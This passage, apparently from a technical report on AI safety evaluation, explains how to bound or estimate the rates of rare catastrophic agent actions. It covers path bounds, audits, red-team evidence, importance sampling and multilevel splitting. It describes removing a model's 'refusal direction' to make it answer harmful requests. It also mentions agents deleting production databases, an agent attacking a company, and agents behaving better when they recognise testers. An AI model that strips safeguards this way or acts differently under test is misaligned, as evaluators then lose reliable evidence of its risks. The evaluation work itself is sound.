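The path bound holds despite correlation between episodes, which in the previous section could raise a bound from 3 in 10,000 to 150 in 10,000 or even to 95%. It holds because p_t depends on the history. Suppose an agent fails either in every episode or in none. After one clean episode we know it is the kind that never fails, so every later p_t is zero and the sum of all the p_t stays below 3. The path bound is correct, but we can't use it to infer how likely the agent was to be the kind that always fails.

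For an agent that starts every episode afresh, p_t can be the elicitation probability of the task on test t. If 200 tasks produce no catastrophic actions in 50 runs each, the average elicitation probability *of those 200 tasks* is below 3 in 10,000, regardless of the intraclass correlation. The higher bounds in the previous section apply to the population from which the 200 tasks came.

The gap between the tests and real use can be just as large when testers choose tasks based on earlier results. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time when its credentials don't work, which happens in 1% of real episodes, and never fails otherwise. Its real failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A tester runs two tasks with broken credentials, finds that they crash the test machine, and switches to easier tasks with working credentials. There is an 81% chance that all 10,000 tests are clean. An upper bound of 3 in 10,000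 on the path average is then correct, but it is less than a third of the real rate.

The real rate is lower than the path average if the chosen tasks were harder than real ones. That is often plausible when the tester was looking for trouble, but it assumes the tester knew where to look. A clean record can't confirm this, since a tester who looks in the wrong places also finds nothing.

### Reweighting tasks to match real use

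A tester can close this gap by choosing tasks at random with known probabilities. Let v_t(s) be the probability of choosing task s for test t, which may depend on earlier results, with w(s) and q(s) its share of real use and elicitation probability, as before. Suppose w(s) is never more than R times v_t(s), for any task at any point in the test. If the agent starts each episode afresh, its chance of failing on test t is

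p_t = Σ v_t(s) q(s) ≥ Σ w(s) q(s)/R = p/R.

After n clean tests, the path bound gives np/R < 3, so p < 3R/n. The correction is the same as for a fixed set of test tasks, but the tester can now shift attention between tasks during the test, as long as every real task always has some chance of being selected.

Keeping R small conflicts with concentrating tests on risky tasks. Suppose 1% of real tasks are risky because the agent holds administrator credentials, and a tester runs 5,000 risky and 5,000 ordinary tasks and sees no failures. Ordinary tasks make up 99% of real use but only half of the tests, so they are 1.98 times as common in real use and the bound is 5.9 × 10⁻⁴. Bounding the two groups separately, with the 5% error split equally between them, gives about 7 × 10⁻⁴. If all 10,000 tasks had been drawn from real use, the bound would have been 3 × 10⁻⁴, about half as high as with the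 concentrated tests.

The bound is a hundred times lower if the tester knows on other grounds that ordinary tasks are safe. If an agent without administrator credentials cannot delete a database, only the risky tasks count, and the bound is 0.01 × 3/5,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁶. The data are the same, so the improvement comes entirely from the argument about permissions. If that argument is wrong and ordinary tasks fail once in 10,000 episodes, the real rate is at least 16 times the claimed bound, but 5,000 ordinary episodes will still show no failures 61% of the time.

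Reweighting does more for the estimate once failures appear. If the agent fails in five of the 5,000 risky tests and in none of the ordinary ones, the raw failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴, but the reweighted estimate for real use is only 1 × 10⁻⁵. The upper bound stays high, however, because a failure on an ordinary task would count 99 times as much as one on a risky task, and the guarantee has to allow for it. (Importance sampling, the subject of the next section, applies similar weights to the agent's own outputs.)

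Li and colleagues had the same difficulty when comparing poker agents. They used a correction for luck that cut the variance of the results by a median factor of 54. With it, a confidence sequence that is valid only for large samples reached its target precision with 74 times fewer hands. An exact confidence sequence needed only 1.37 times fewer, because its width depends on the largest possible payoff. The large-sample sequence would be no use for a rare catastrophic action, because its width is proportional to the observed standard deviation and so, like the Wald interval's, is zero after a clean record.

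### Choosing which results to check

*CELEUS* (2026) uses known selection probabilities for a different purpose, which is to save labels. The tester has a fixed pool of N items and has already run the model on all of them, but checking an answer is expensive. A cheap model predicts the loss on each item (1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), and the method favours items where it expects this prediction to be furthest off. If the item picked at step t has true loss ℓ and predicted loss g, and its selection probability was v_t, the estimate of the pool's average loss is

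S_t = (true losses of items checked earlier + predicted losses of all other items)/N + (ℓ − g)/(N v_t).

The last term corrects for the proxy model's errors. Dividing by v_t makes the correction right on average even though the method picks some items much more often than others. A betting game on these estimates then gives a confidence sequence.

On three benchmarks of 68,000 to 128,000 items, *CELEUS* narrowed the interval to five percentage points with 54% to 62% fewer labels than a betting method with uniform sampling. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, it needed 3,242 labels, compared with 8,144 for uniform sampling. The study also tested an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which uses the same results to group the items and to compute the interval. In a simulation built to expose this weakness, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared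 with 2.1% for CELEUS.

These savings apply to error rates of several per cent and largely disappear for rare failures. To limit the weights, CELEUS gives every remaining item at least 40% of the chance it would have under uniform sampling. This makes R 2.5, so n checks without a failure bound the share of failures in the pool by 7.5/n, compared with 3/n for uniform sampling, as if only the 40% of picks made at random counted towards the guarantee.

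Extending the result from the pool to the population adds more uncertainty. CELEUS splits its 5% error budget equally between the two steps and uses Hoeffding's inequality for the second, which adds √(ln 80/(2N)) to each side of the interval for a pool of N items. At these pool sizes that is 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Reducing this margin to 1 in 100,000 would take a pool of about 22 billion items, partly because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how small the rate is. If a pool of 300,000 independent items contained no failures, the rule of three would give the same precision.

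The method might still be useful for reading agent transcripts, where the episodes are already over and reviewers have limited time. A detector's suspicion score could serve as the predicted loss. But if reviewers read 3,000 unflagged transcripts under the 40% rule and find nothing, the bound on missed events is 0.25%, compared with 0.1% if they read 3,000 at random.

### Audits that look for failure modes

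Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, give up on the average rate and ask whether a system has a *failure mode*. They define this as a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of the population and on which the average score falls below a threshold. An auditor repeatedly picks a group, draws a case from it and scores the answer. Two opposed hypotheses are under test:

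- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it shows that the system is not robust.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that the search will have settled on failure modes by test m, the auditor's budget. Rejecting it means that the system passes this audit.

Each hypothesis has its own betting game, and the audit ends when either fortune reaches $20. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the chance of a wrong verdict stays at 5% without further correction.

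In these games, a system can fail much sooner than it can pass. With a threshold of 85%, a sceptic who bets that the true accuracy is 50% multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.15, or 3.3, after each wrong answer. Three wrong answers in a row turn $1 into $37 and end the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that before test m no valid procedure can pass a system more often than its error rate allows, because the auditor might still find failures in later tests.

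A pass is also weak evidence on its own. It shows only that at some point after test m the auditor was still choosing a group with acceptable performance. It certifies that the system has no failure modes only if the auditor's strategy is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the groups the auditor picks eventually score below the threshold. Even then, passing is equivalent to having no failure modes only in the limit of an unlimited budget. No finite audit can verify that a strategy is consistent, although an auditor who keeps sampling widely has more reason to assume it than one who follows a few hunches.

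The experiments show the danger of a weak auditor. Zhou and colleagues took 448 graduate-level science questions from the benchmark GPQA and simulated models whose accuracy was as low as 25% in chemistry but reached the 85% threshold in biology and physics. An auditor who already knew the weakness could reject the model's hypothesis after 15 to 25 observations. An adaptive auditor had to find it from the results and took longer, but still did much better than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, who often passed models that had a failure mode. These passes were formally correct, since the model had survived that particular audit, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence of robustness.

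In a second experiment, the researchers audited a system that extracts facts about patients' housing, substance use and other circumstances from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% by category. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the categories with low accuracy, even though it had no access to the category labels.

About 20 observations can therefore be enough for a conclusion, but in these experiments every conclusion that early was a finding of failure, because the auditor had to use its full budget of 40 tests before passing a system. The weaknesses were also large. The failure modes covered at least 5% of cases, and a model that gets most of the chemistry questions wrong takes few tests to detect. If the threshold were a 99.99% rate of clean episodes, the auditor would need at least 29,956 clean tests to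 pass a system, the same as under the rule of three. When the auditor writes the cases instead of drawing them from real data, the verdict applies to the kind of cases it writes.

### What a failed red-team search shows

If a red team makes 500 attempts to provoke a catastrophic action, each informed by the ones before, and all of them fail, the path bound implies that the average chance of success over those attempts was below 3/500, or 0.6%. The bound holds however the team adapted, but it does not cover attempts the team did not make, so an untried prompt could still work every time.

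When a claim is about what another red team would achieve, each whole campaign counts as one trial. Kaur counts a repeat campaign as independent only if it starts from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. After three independent campaigns have failed, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 63%, and after ten it is still 26%.

Failed campaigns can be much stronger evidence about whether an agent is safe or unsafe. In Kaur's illustration, campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so each failure divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, and three failures divide them by 729. If campaigns instead succeed against 85% of safe systems, five failures in a row lower the odds by less than one failure did at the 10% rate.

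The 90% has to come from a positive control, a model known to be capable of the harmful action, on which the team first tries its methods. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the red team's success rate against them, so readers cannot judge how much evidence a failed search provides. Even a published rate would be too high if the agent under test recognises the red team and behaves better than the control did.

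A successful search proves that the agent can take the action, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding an input that triggers a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. To estimate that rate, the tester has to know how much more likely the failure was under the search than in ordinary use.

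## Importance sampling: making the rare action common and reweighting

A tester who never sees a rare action can alter the agent so that it takes the action often. The altered agent fails more often than the original, but if the tester knows how many times more likely the alteration made each harmful run, they can divide each run's count by that factor and average over all runs to estimate the original rate. This method is called *importance sampling*, and it is a standard way to estimate the chance of large losses in finance and breakdowns in engineering.

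It is simplest for one fixed task. A language model draws each token of its output at random from a set of probabilities, so the same task can end in a deletion on one run and not on the next. Let P(y) be the probability that the original agent produces the output y, and let Φ(y) be 1 if y contains the event and 0 if it doesn't. Write μ for the elicitation probability of the task. The altered agent, called the *proposal*, produces y with probability Q(y). Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) gives

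μ = Σ P(y) Φ(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × Φ(y).

The ratio w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is the *importance weight* of the output. With N outputs from the proposal, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) Φ(yᵢ).

Suppose the original agent takes the harmful action once in 10,000 runs, the proposal takes it in half of its runs, and each harmful output is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal. A hundred runs of the proposal would include about 50 with the harmful action, each weighted by 1/5,000, so the estimate would be (50 × 1/5,000) / 100, or 1 in 10,000. A hundred runs of the original agent would have about a 1% chance of including any.

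The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated studies, if Q(y) is above zero for every harmful output the original agent can produce. Ordinary software settings can break this condition. Many systems draw each token only from the 10 or 20 most likely, and a proposal restricted this way can never produce a harmful output that needs a less likely token. The tester also has to compute P(y) with the sampling settings the agent has in real use, because changing the sampling randomness changes μ.

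### Weights for a whole episode

A model's probability for an output is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the weight is a product too:

w(y) = Π P(yₗ | y₁ … yₗ₋₁) / Q(yₗ | y₁ … yₗ₋₁).

In an agent's episode, the environment also contributes text. Let aₜ be the agent's output at step t, eₜ the environment's reply, and hₜ everything that came before. The original agent produces the whole trajectory with probability

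Π P(aₜ | hₜ) × E(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ),

where E is the probability of the environment's reply. The proposal's probability has Q in place of P and the same E. When we divide one by the other, every E cancels, and the weight is the product of P(aₜ | hₜ)/Q(aₜ | hₜ) over the agent's own outputs. The tester therefore doesn't need to know how likely a database was to return a particular error message. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the same formula for conversations, in which a simulated user takes the place of the environment. The agent's written reasoning does count, since the agent generates it.

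The cancellation requires the environment to respond to the same history in the same way under both agents. A file system in a fresh sandbox does this, but a server that times out may not if the alteration slows the agent. A shared environment fails this requirement because earlier runs of the proposal can leave changes that affect later ones. Isolation also matters for safety, since the proposal is an agent deliberately made more dangerous.

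To estimate a rate over many tasks, the tester draws tasks at random from real use, runs the proposal on each and averages the weighted results. The probability of drawing each task is the same for both agents, so it also cancels out of the weight.

### Scarce events and uneven weights

A formula in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, by Yang, Mittal and colleagues, separates two reasons why such an estimate can be imprecise. Let r be the probability that the proposal produces the event. Then

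Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term in the brackets is large when the event is still rare under the proposal. The second measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different harmful outputs. χ² is the average of (P_E(y)/Q_E(y) − 1)² over the proposal's harmful outputs, where P_E and Q_E are the original agent's and the proposal's distributions over harmful outputs alone. χ² is zero if the proposal makes every harmful output more likely by the same factor.

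With direct sampling, r equals μ and χ² is zero, so the relative error is about 1/√(Nμ), as in the first section. With r = 0.5 and equal weights, a thousand samples give a relative error of 3.2%, however rare the event was under the original agent. If half of the original agent's harmful outputs take a form that makes up only one in 400 of the proposal's harmful outputs, χ² is about 99 and the relative error from the same number of samples rises to 45%.

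The ideal proposal would produce only harmful outputs, each 1/μ times as likely as under the agent's original distribution. The estimate would then have zero variance, but building this proposal requires already knowing μ.

Uneven weights become much harder to avoid as outputs get longer, because small differences between P and Q multiply. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that in fairly general conditions an accurate estimate takes about e^D samples. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a rare event is the average of ln(P_E(y)/Q(y)) over the original agent's harmful outputs. With direct sampling, D is ln(1/μ), so an accurate estimate takes about 1/μ samples. A proposal is therefore worth using only if it brings D below ln(1/μ), which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event.

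The divergence adds up over tokens. If it averages 0.01 per token, this rule requires about two samples for a 50-token output and 22,000 for a 1,000-token output. At about 1,400 tokens, the proposal is no better than direct sampling for a one-in-a-million event, and at 10,000 tokens it would require around 10⁴³ samples.

A study with too few samples usually gives an estimate that is too low. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) sets out the relevant part of Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem. If the tester draws only e^(D − t) samples, the probability that the estimate reaches even a fraction 1 − δ of the truth is at most

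e^(−t/2) + P(ln ℓ ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ),

where ℓ is the ratio P_E(y)/Q(y) for a harmful output of the original agent. If most values of ln ℓ lie close to D, both terms shrink quickly as t grows. Someone who wants an upper bound on a dangerous action should worry about this more than about noise.

### Steering a model's activations

Angell and colleagues build their proposals by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They average the activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones, and take the difference as a "refusal direction". Subtracting part of this direction while the model writes makes it more willing to answer harmful requests. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they can also have the steered model write only the first part of an answer and the original write the rest, and can mix the two models' probabilities at each token.

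Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but makes the weights more uneven. To choose the steering settings, the researchers draw answers under many random settings, weight the harmful ones, and select the setting under which those weighted answers are most probable. On every model they tested, this setting gave smaller errors than the alternatives.

The experiment used the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Estimates from 1,000 weighted answers mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and it could estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

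These comparisons provide little evidence about rarer events. A request that produced one harmful answer in 10,000 has a 95% interval from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000, so the lowest reference values are very rough. The comparisons also exclude requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples. The method has produced much smaller estimates, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, but these are too small to check by direct sampling.

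A precise estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to real use. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. If users were equally likely to choose any of those 26 wordings, the average would be at least 0.01, and the estimate for the original wording would barely affect it.

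Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, used Qwen 3 4B with its refusal direction removed as the proposal, without tuning it to keep the weights even. They took prompts that had produced no harmful answers in 100 attempts and tried to identify which would produce at least one in 100,000. Importance sampling did worse than their own method, which extrapolates from a series of blends between the original and modified models. This fits with Angell and colleagues' finding that tuning matters. However, the test measures how well each method ranks prompts, and a method can rank prompts well while getting their probabilities wrong.

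### Changing a model's parameters

Yang and colleagues change the parameters of the model instead, which allows more complicated alterations than adding or removing one direction. Their method, *iterative unalignment*, starts with a copy of the original model and trains it in rounds. In round t, the current copy writes B outputs, and the training adjusts its parameters to increase

J = (1/B) Σ [S(yᵢ) − λₜ R(yᵢ)].

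The *surrogate* S rewards progress towards the event. Without it, training would have nothing to learn from, because a batch of ordinary outputs almost never contains the event. If the event is that a certain word appears, S is the average log-probability of that word across all positions, which the tester can compute even when the word never appears. The penalty R adds up the divergence between the copy's and the original's next-token probabilities at each step. Training raises λₜ when the weights in the current batch become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary.

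The surrogate only guides the search, and Φ still determines which outputs count. For an agent that has to gain extra permissions and then delete something, the surrogate could reward delete commands alone. Many of the resulting runs would fail for lack of permissions, which wastes samples but doesn't bias the estimate. Leaving some forms of the event out of the surrogate is much worse, because training may then make them less likely than they were in the original model, and the penalty can't reverse that.

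Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most of these events, a particular token appeared in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Such events are harmless, but their true probabilities are known. For each ordinary output, they added up the token's probability at each position until it first appeared. The average of these sums is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even if the token never appears. From about a million outputs, the method estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of around 1%.

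For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, importance sampling needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of repeated estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, while direct sampling would have needed 92 million. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, the average reduction was more than 800-fold, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for GPT-2 were typically within a factor of about 15 of the truth. A tester who wanted a cautious figure would have to multiply an estimate by at least that factor, even for events like these, which the surrogate describes exactly.

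The savings were smaller when the event required three words in the same ten-token output. The table gives the number of samples needed for the same factor-of-ten accuracy with GPT-2.

| Words required | Probability | Direct samples | Weighted samples | Saving in samples | Saving including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in this order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12× | 0.02× |
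| "a", "the", "king", in this order | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 388× | 1.4× |
| "the", "was", "connect", in this order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |
| "the", "was", "and", in any order | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 1.8× | 0.007× |
| "a", "the", "king", in any order | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,118 | 384 | 39× | 0.2× |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196× | 11× |

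Three words can appear in six different orders, and the proposal distribution has to raise the probability of each by about the same factor. Deleting a database is probably more like the cases in the second half of the table than those in the first, because an agent can combine the necessary steps in many ways.

The direct sample counts in the table are about 3/μ, consistent with the rule of three. Training a proposal took as long as drawing roughly 50,000 to 70,000 direct samples, so in these tests it saved time only for events rarer than about one in 20,000. The remaining family of events consisted of outputs that a classifier rated as profane. At the strictest threshold, GPT-2 needed 64 weighted samples instead of 34,858 direct ones, but training the proposal would probably have taken more time than it saved.

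Yang and colleagues also used their objective to train a single steering vector, but its advantage shrank as they required more accuracy. When they chose the vector by trial and selection instead of training, it gave no measurable saving on 50-token outputs. They did not run Angell and colleagues' method, because choosing its settings requires some harmful outputs, which are too rare here. Which kind of proposal works better on the same harmful behaviour is therefore still unknown.

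### An estimate that misses a route

Suppose an agent deletes a production database once in a million runs of some task. In a tenth of those deletions it types a database command, and in the rest it calls the cloud provider's API, as the PocketOS agent did. A tester builds a proposal distribution using a surrogate that rewards the database command.

| Route | Original agent | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
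| Database command | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Call to the cloud provider | 9 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | 900 |

A thousand runs of the proposal produce about 500 deletions, all by database command. The estimate is 500 × (2 × 10⁻⁷)/1,000 = 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true probability. Its apparent relative error is 3.2%, so the usual calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.05 × 10⁻⁷.

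This estimate is still unbiased, because the cloud call has a positive probability under the proposal. If a million testers repeated the study, about 999,999 of them would report 10⁻⁷. The other would see a cloud deletion, with its weight of 900, and report 0.9. The reports average to the correct 10⁻⁶, but a tester who runs the study once will almost certainly report a tenth of that. The true relative error, from the variance formula, is about 90,000%.

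The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, which for importance weights is (Σw)²/Σw² over the harmful samples. In this example all 500 observed weights are equal, so it is 500, the maximum. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful outputs missing from the sample can make χ² arbitrarily large while the effective sample size still looks good. Another common check is whether the weights of all outputs, harmful or not, average 1. The missing route contributes 0.0000009 to that average, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary noise.

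Running the same proposal for longer doesn't solve the problem either. It would take about 3 billion runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a cloud deletion, the main danger, which is about 900 times the 3.3 million runs needed with the original agent.

The bound in this example falls below the true probability in nearly every repeated study, so it fails as an upper bound. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes the same failure in tests of physical systems, where importance sampling can underestimate a probability with no sign of the error in the results. The paper calls this more dangerous than a large error that the tester can see.

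*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) obtains a guaranteed upper bound, but only by assuming, roughly, that if a combination of conditions causes a failure, making any of them more extreme will too. That may be reasonable for a car that approaches an obstacle too fast, but nobody has found a comparable way to order the text an agent writes from less to more extreme.

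A tester can get a guarantee without such an assumption by using the original agent for a fixed share of the runs. If half of 1,000 runs come from the original agent and none of those contains the event, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/500. This bound is valid, but it doesn't use the 500 runs from the proposal.

A tester can also look for missed routes by collecting harmful trajectories from earlier models, red teams or real incidents and computing P/Q for each, which doesn't require the agent to produce them again. In the example, a single recorded cloud deletion would have a weight of 900, compared with observed weights of 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the tester would know that the proposal was inadequate. Building several proposals with different surrogates can also help find missed routes. Neither check can reveal a route that nobody has thought of or recorded.

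### Guaranteed lower bounds

The estimate from the flawed proposal can still be used to set a lower bound. Importance weights are never negative and the estimate is correct on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of studies. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound, here 5 × 10⁻⁹, regardless of what the proposal missed.

Nazeri and colleagues compute lower bounds that need no confidence level. They treat all possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. A branch's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which the model supplies exactly. Different branches can't both occur in one answer, so the total probability of any set of harmful branches is at most μ. The search for harmful branches can use any rule of thumb, and a bad rule only makes the bound lower.

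The method assumes that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever follows it, so the search can stop at the first harmful token and count every continuation as harmful. This assumption holds for an irreversible deletion but not for an event such as "the agent leaves the database deleted at the end", because the agent might restore the database.

In the experiments, the search followed branches that were probable and close to a harmful direction in the model's activations. It was restricted to the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step and had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, with each answer limited to 128 tokens. The table compares some of the results with the 95% intervals from ordinary sampling with the same budget.

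| Model and prompt | Sampling randomness (temperature) | Guaranteed lower bound | Interval from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 0.4 | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0 to 0.264 |
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 1.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 to 0.264 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 0.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 to 0.100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 1.0 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 0.102 |

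The lower bounds rule out a probability of zero, which sampling could not do, but they aren't estimates. A bound of 10⁻³⁴ is compatible with almost any true value. The difference between the two bank-robbery results may reflect how easily the search found harmful branches at each setting, so ranking settings or models by their lower bounds would be wrong.

The guarantee also depends on the detector. In the explosives tests, the detector flagged any answer that contained one of three chemical names, and some of the flagged answers began as general information. False alarms like these can push a lower bound above the true probability of harm, while missed events only lower the bound.

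In the database example, a tree search that finds only the database command would give a correct lower bound on the probability, and that bound would be below 10⁻⁷. Such a bound can disprove a safety claim if the claimed limit is even lower, but it can't support one. An upper bound from the same tree would require harmless branches that together cover almost all of the probability. To show that μ is below one in a million, they would have to cover 99.9999% of it.

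### From short outputs to agent episodes

Yang and colleagues' longest outputs had 50 tokens, Nazeri and colleagues' had 128, and Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first. An agent's episode can be thousands of times longer. If each action takes 100 tokens, the roughly 1,800 actions that Claude Opus 4.7 took before attacking a real company come to 180,000 tokens. At that length, importance sampling for a one-in-a-million event becomes worse than direct sampling if the proposal diverges from the original by more than 0.00008 per token on average.

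Small numerical errors also matter in episodes this long. If the software that computes P overestimates log-probabilities by 0.0001 per token, the weight of a 180,000-token episode is 66 million times too large. Outside evaluators usually cannot use these methods at all, because the methods require the model's parameters or at least its token probabilities, and companies rarely provide either for their best models.

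Lower bounds from a generation tree also depend on the probabilities of the environment's replies, which cancel in an importance weight but not in the probability of a branch. A tester would need to know these probabilities or use a deterministic environment. Even then, a single long branch has a negligible probability. If the agent's tokens have an average probability of 74%, one particular sequence of 10,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰⁰.

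The most promising remedy is to alter the agent only briefly. Tokens that the original agent writes have a ratio of exactly 1, and text from the environment doesn't change the weight, so a long episode is manageable if the alteration covers only the 200 tokens around the dangerous decision. The allowance for a one-in-a-million event is then about 0.07 per token. But the tester has to know where that decision will come, and the agent has to reach it without being altered. If the agent seldom gets into the dangerous situation, the tester also has to estimate how often it does, using a method that works through the episode in stages.

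## Splitting: reaching the rare action in stages

Before an agent deletes a production database, it may run into an obstacle, look for a way around it and find a credential it was never meant to use. *Multilevel splitting* uses these earlier steps. The tester picks out the episodes that come closest to the harmful action and restarts many copies of the unaltered agent from the points they reached. Because the original agent writes every token, the method needs no importance weights, which can become uneven in long episodes.

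### How splitting works

The tester needs a score that rises as an episode approaches the event, and a series of levels on that score. For the deletion of a production database, there might be six levels: a command fails for lack of permission, the agent looks for other credentials, it opens a file that contains some, it logs in to the production system, it lists the databases there, and it deletes one. The rate is then a product of conditional probabilities:

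p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × ⋯ × P(level 6 | level 5).

Suppose each of these is 0.1, so that the rate is 1 in a million. The tester estimates them one at a time:

1. Run 1,000 episodes from the beginning. Stop each one when it reaches level 1 or ends, and save the 100 or so that reach it.
2. Restart ten copies from each saved point, and let every copy run until it reaches level 2 or ends.
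3. Do the same for the remaining levels, then multiply the six observed proportions.

In the ideal case, the relative variances of the six proportions add up to

6 × (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.054,

which is a relative error of 23%. Direct sampling would take 1/(0.054 × 10⁻⁶), or about 18.5 million episodes, to do as well. Splitting takes 6,000 runs, and most of them start partway through an episode.

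The number of stages matters little as long as the chance of passing each one isn't very small. With the same 6,000 runs, twelve stages with a chance of about 0.32 each would also give an error of 23%, while three stages with a chance of 0.01 each would give 39%. The number of copies made of each saved point matters more. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) cites a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues that suggests keeping the number of runs stable from stage to stage. With 20 copies instead of ten, the number of runs would double at every stage. With five copies, it would halve at every stage, leaving about 30 runs in the sixth.

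A tester who can't choose good levels beforehand can set each one during the study, at the score that the best 10% of runs have reached. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes this adaptive version and the fixed-level one. Both are forms of *sequential Monte Carlo*, a family of methods that move a population of samples forward in steps, copying some and dropping others.

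Splitting can also give very low upper bounds. If the first five stages go as above and none of the 1,000 runs in the last stage deletes a database, the rule of three puts the last stage's probability below 3 in 1,000 and the overall rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Direct sampling would need 100 million episodes without a deletion to give the same bound. But these figures assume that runs within a stage are independent and that every saved point has the same chance of leading to the next level. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) also calls the product estimate unbiased under ideal independent sampling.

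### Restarting an agent partway

To restart an episode, the tester has to save everything that could affect what happens next. This includes the conversation so far, the agent's files and logins, databases, running programs and the clock. Each copy also needs its own isolated environment with simulated outside services, because the real ones can't be returned to an earlier state.

The copies must also differ. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which applies the method to financial derivatives, copies a successful path up to the point where it crossed the level and simulates the rest with fresh randomness. A language model normally gets this randomness from sampling tokens. If the tester turns sampling off and the environment is deterministic, all ten copies of a saved episode will do the same thing, and 1,000 runs will provide no more evidence than 100.

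The score is the hardest requirement to meet. A yes-or-no label is useless because it stays at zero until the event happens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains that the ideal score is the probability that the event will eventually happen, given everything so far. At the start of the output, this is the elicitation probability, so a tester who could compute it wouldn't need splitting. Even for GPT-2 Small and an output of ten tokens, the calculation would cover about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences. Training a model to predict the score is also difficult, because ordinary runs provide almost no positive examples. In practice, testers have to use a rough score, such as the six levels above.

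### Copies with the same ancestors

Copies of an episode share its history. In the example, about 100 runs delete a database in the last stage, but on average they descend from only about 30 of the 1,000 starting episodes. This doesn't harm the estimate if all the points saved at a given stage are equally likely to lead to a deletion. Otherwise, the estimate depends on which few early episodes happened to survive.

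Suppose the agent saves an administrator password before reaching level 1 in one episode in 1,000, and deletes a database only in those episodes. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 episodes contains a saved password. If so, none of the copies in later stages will contain one either, and the estimate will be zero. The true relative error is therefore at least 100%, however many copies the tester runs later. The 23% formula leaves this out because it uses only the six proportions.

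The tester can measure this error by repeating the whole study from scratch and comparing the results. Ten repeats would take 60,000 runs, still about 300 times fewer than direct sampling.

### Routes that skip the levels

Splitting also works badly when the agent can reach the event without passing through the levels. *Approximating committor functions* (2026), on simulations of molecules, states that every path to the event must cross all the levels in order.

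Suppose the route through the six levels has a probability of 1 in a million. A second route, in which the agent mistakes the production database for a test copy and deletes it with a single command, has a probability of 9 in a million, so the true rate is 1 in 100,000. If the tester counts such a deletion as reaching all six levels at once, the estimate is correct on average but usually far too low, as with an importance sampling proposal that misses a route. Only 0.9% of studies will have such a deletion among their first 1,000 episodes and report a rate of about 1 in 1,000. The rest will report about 1 in a million.

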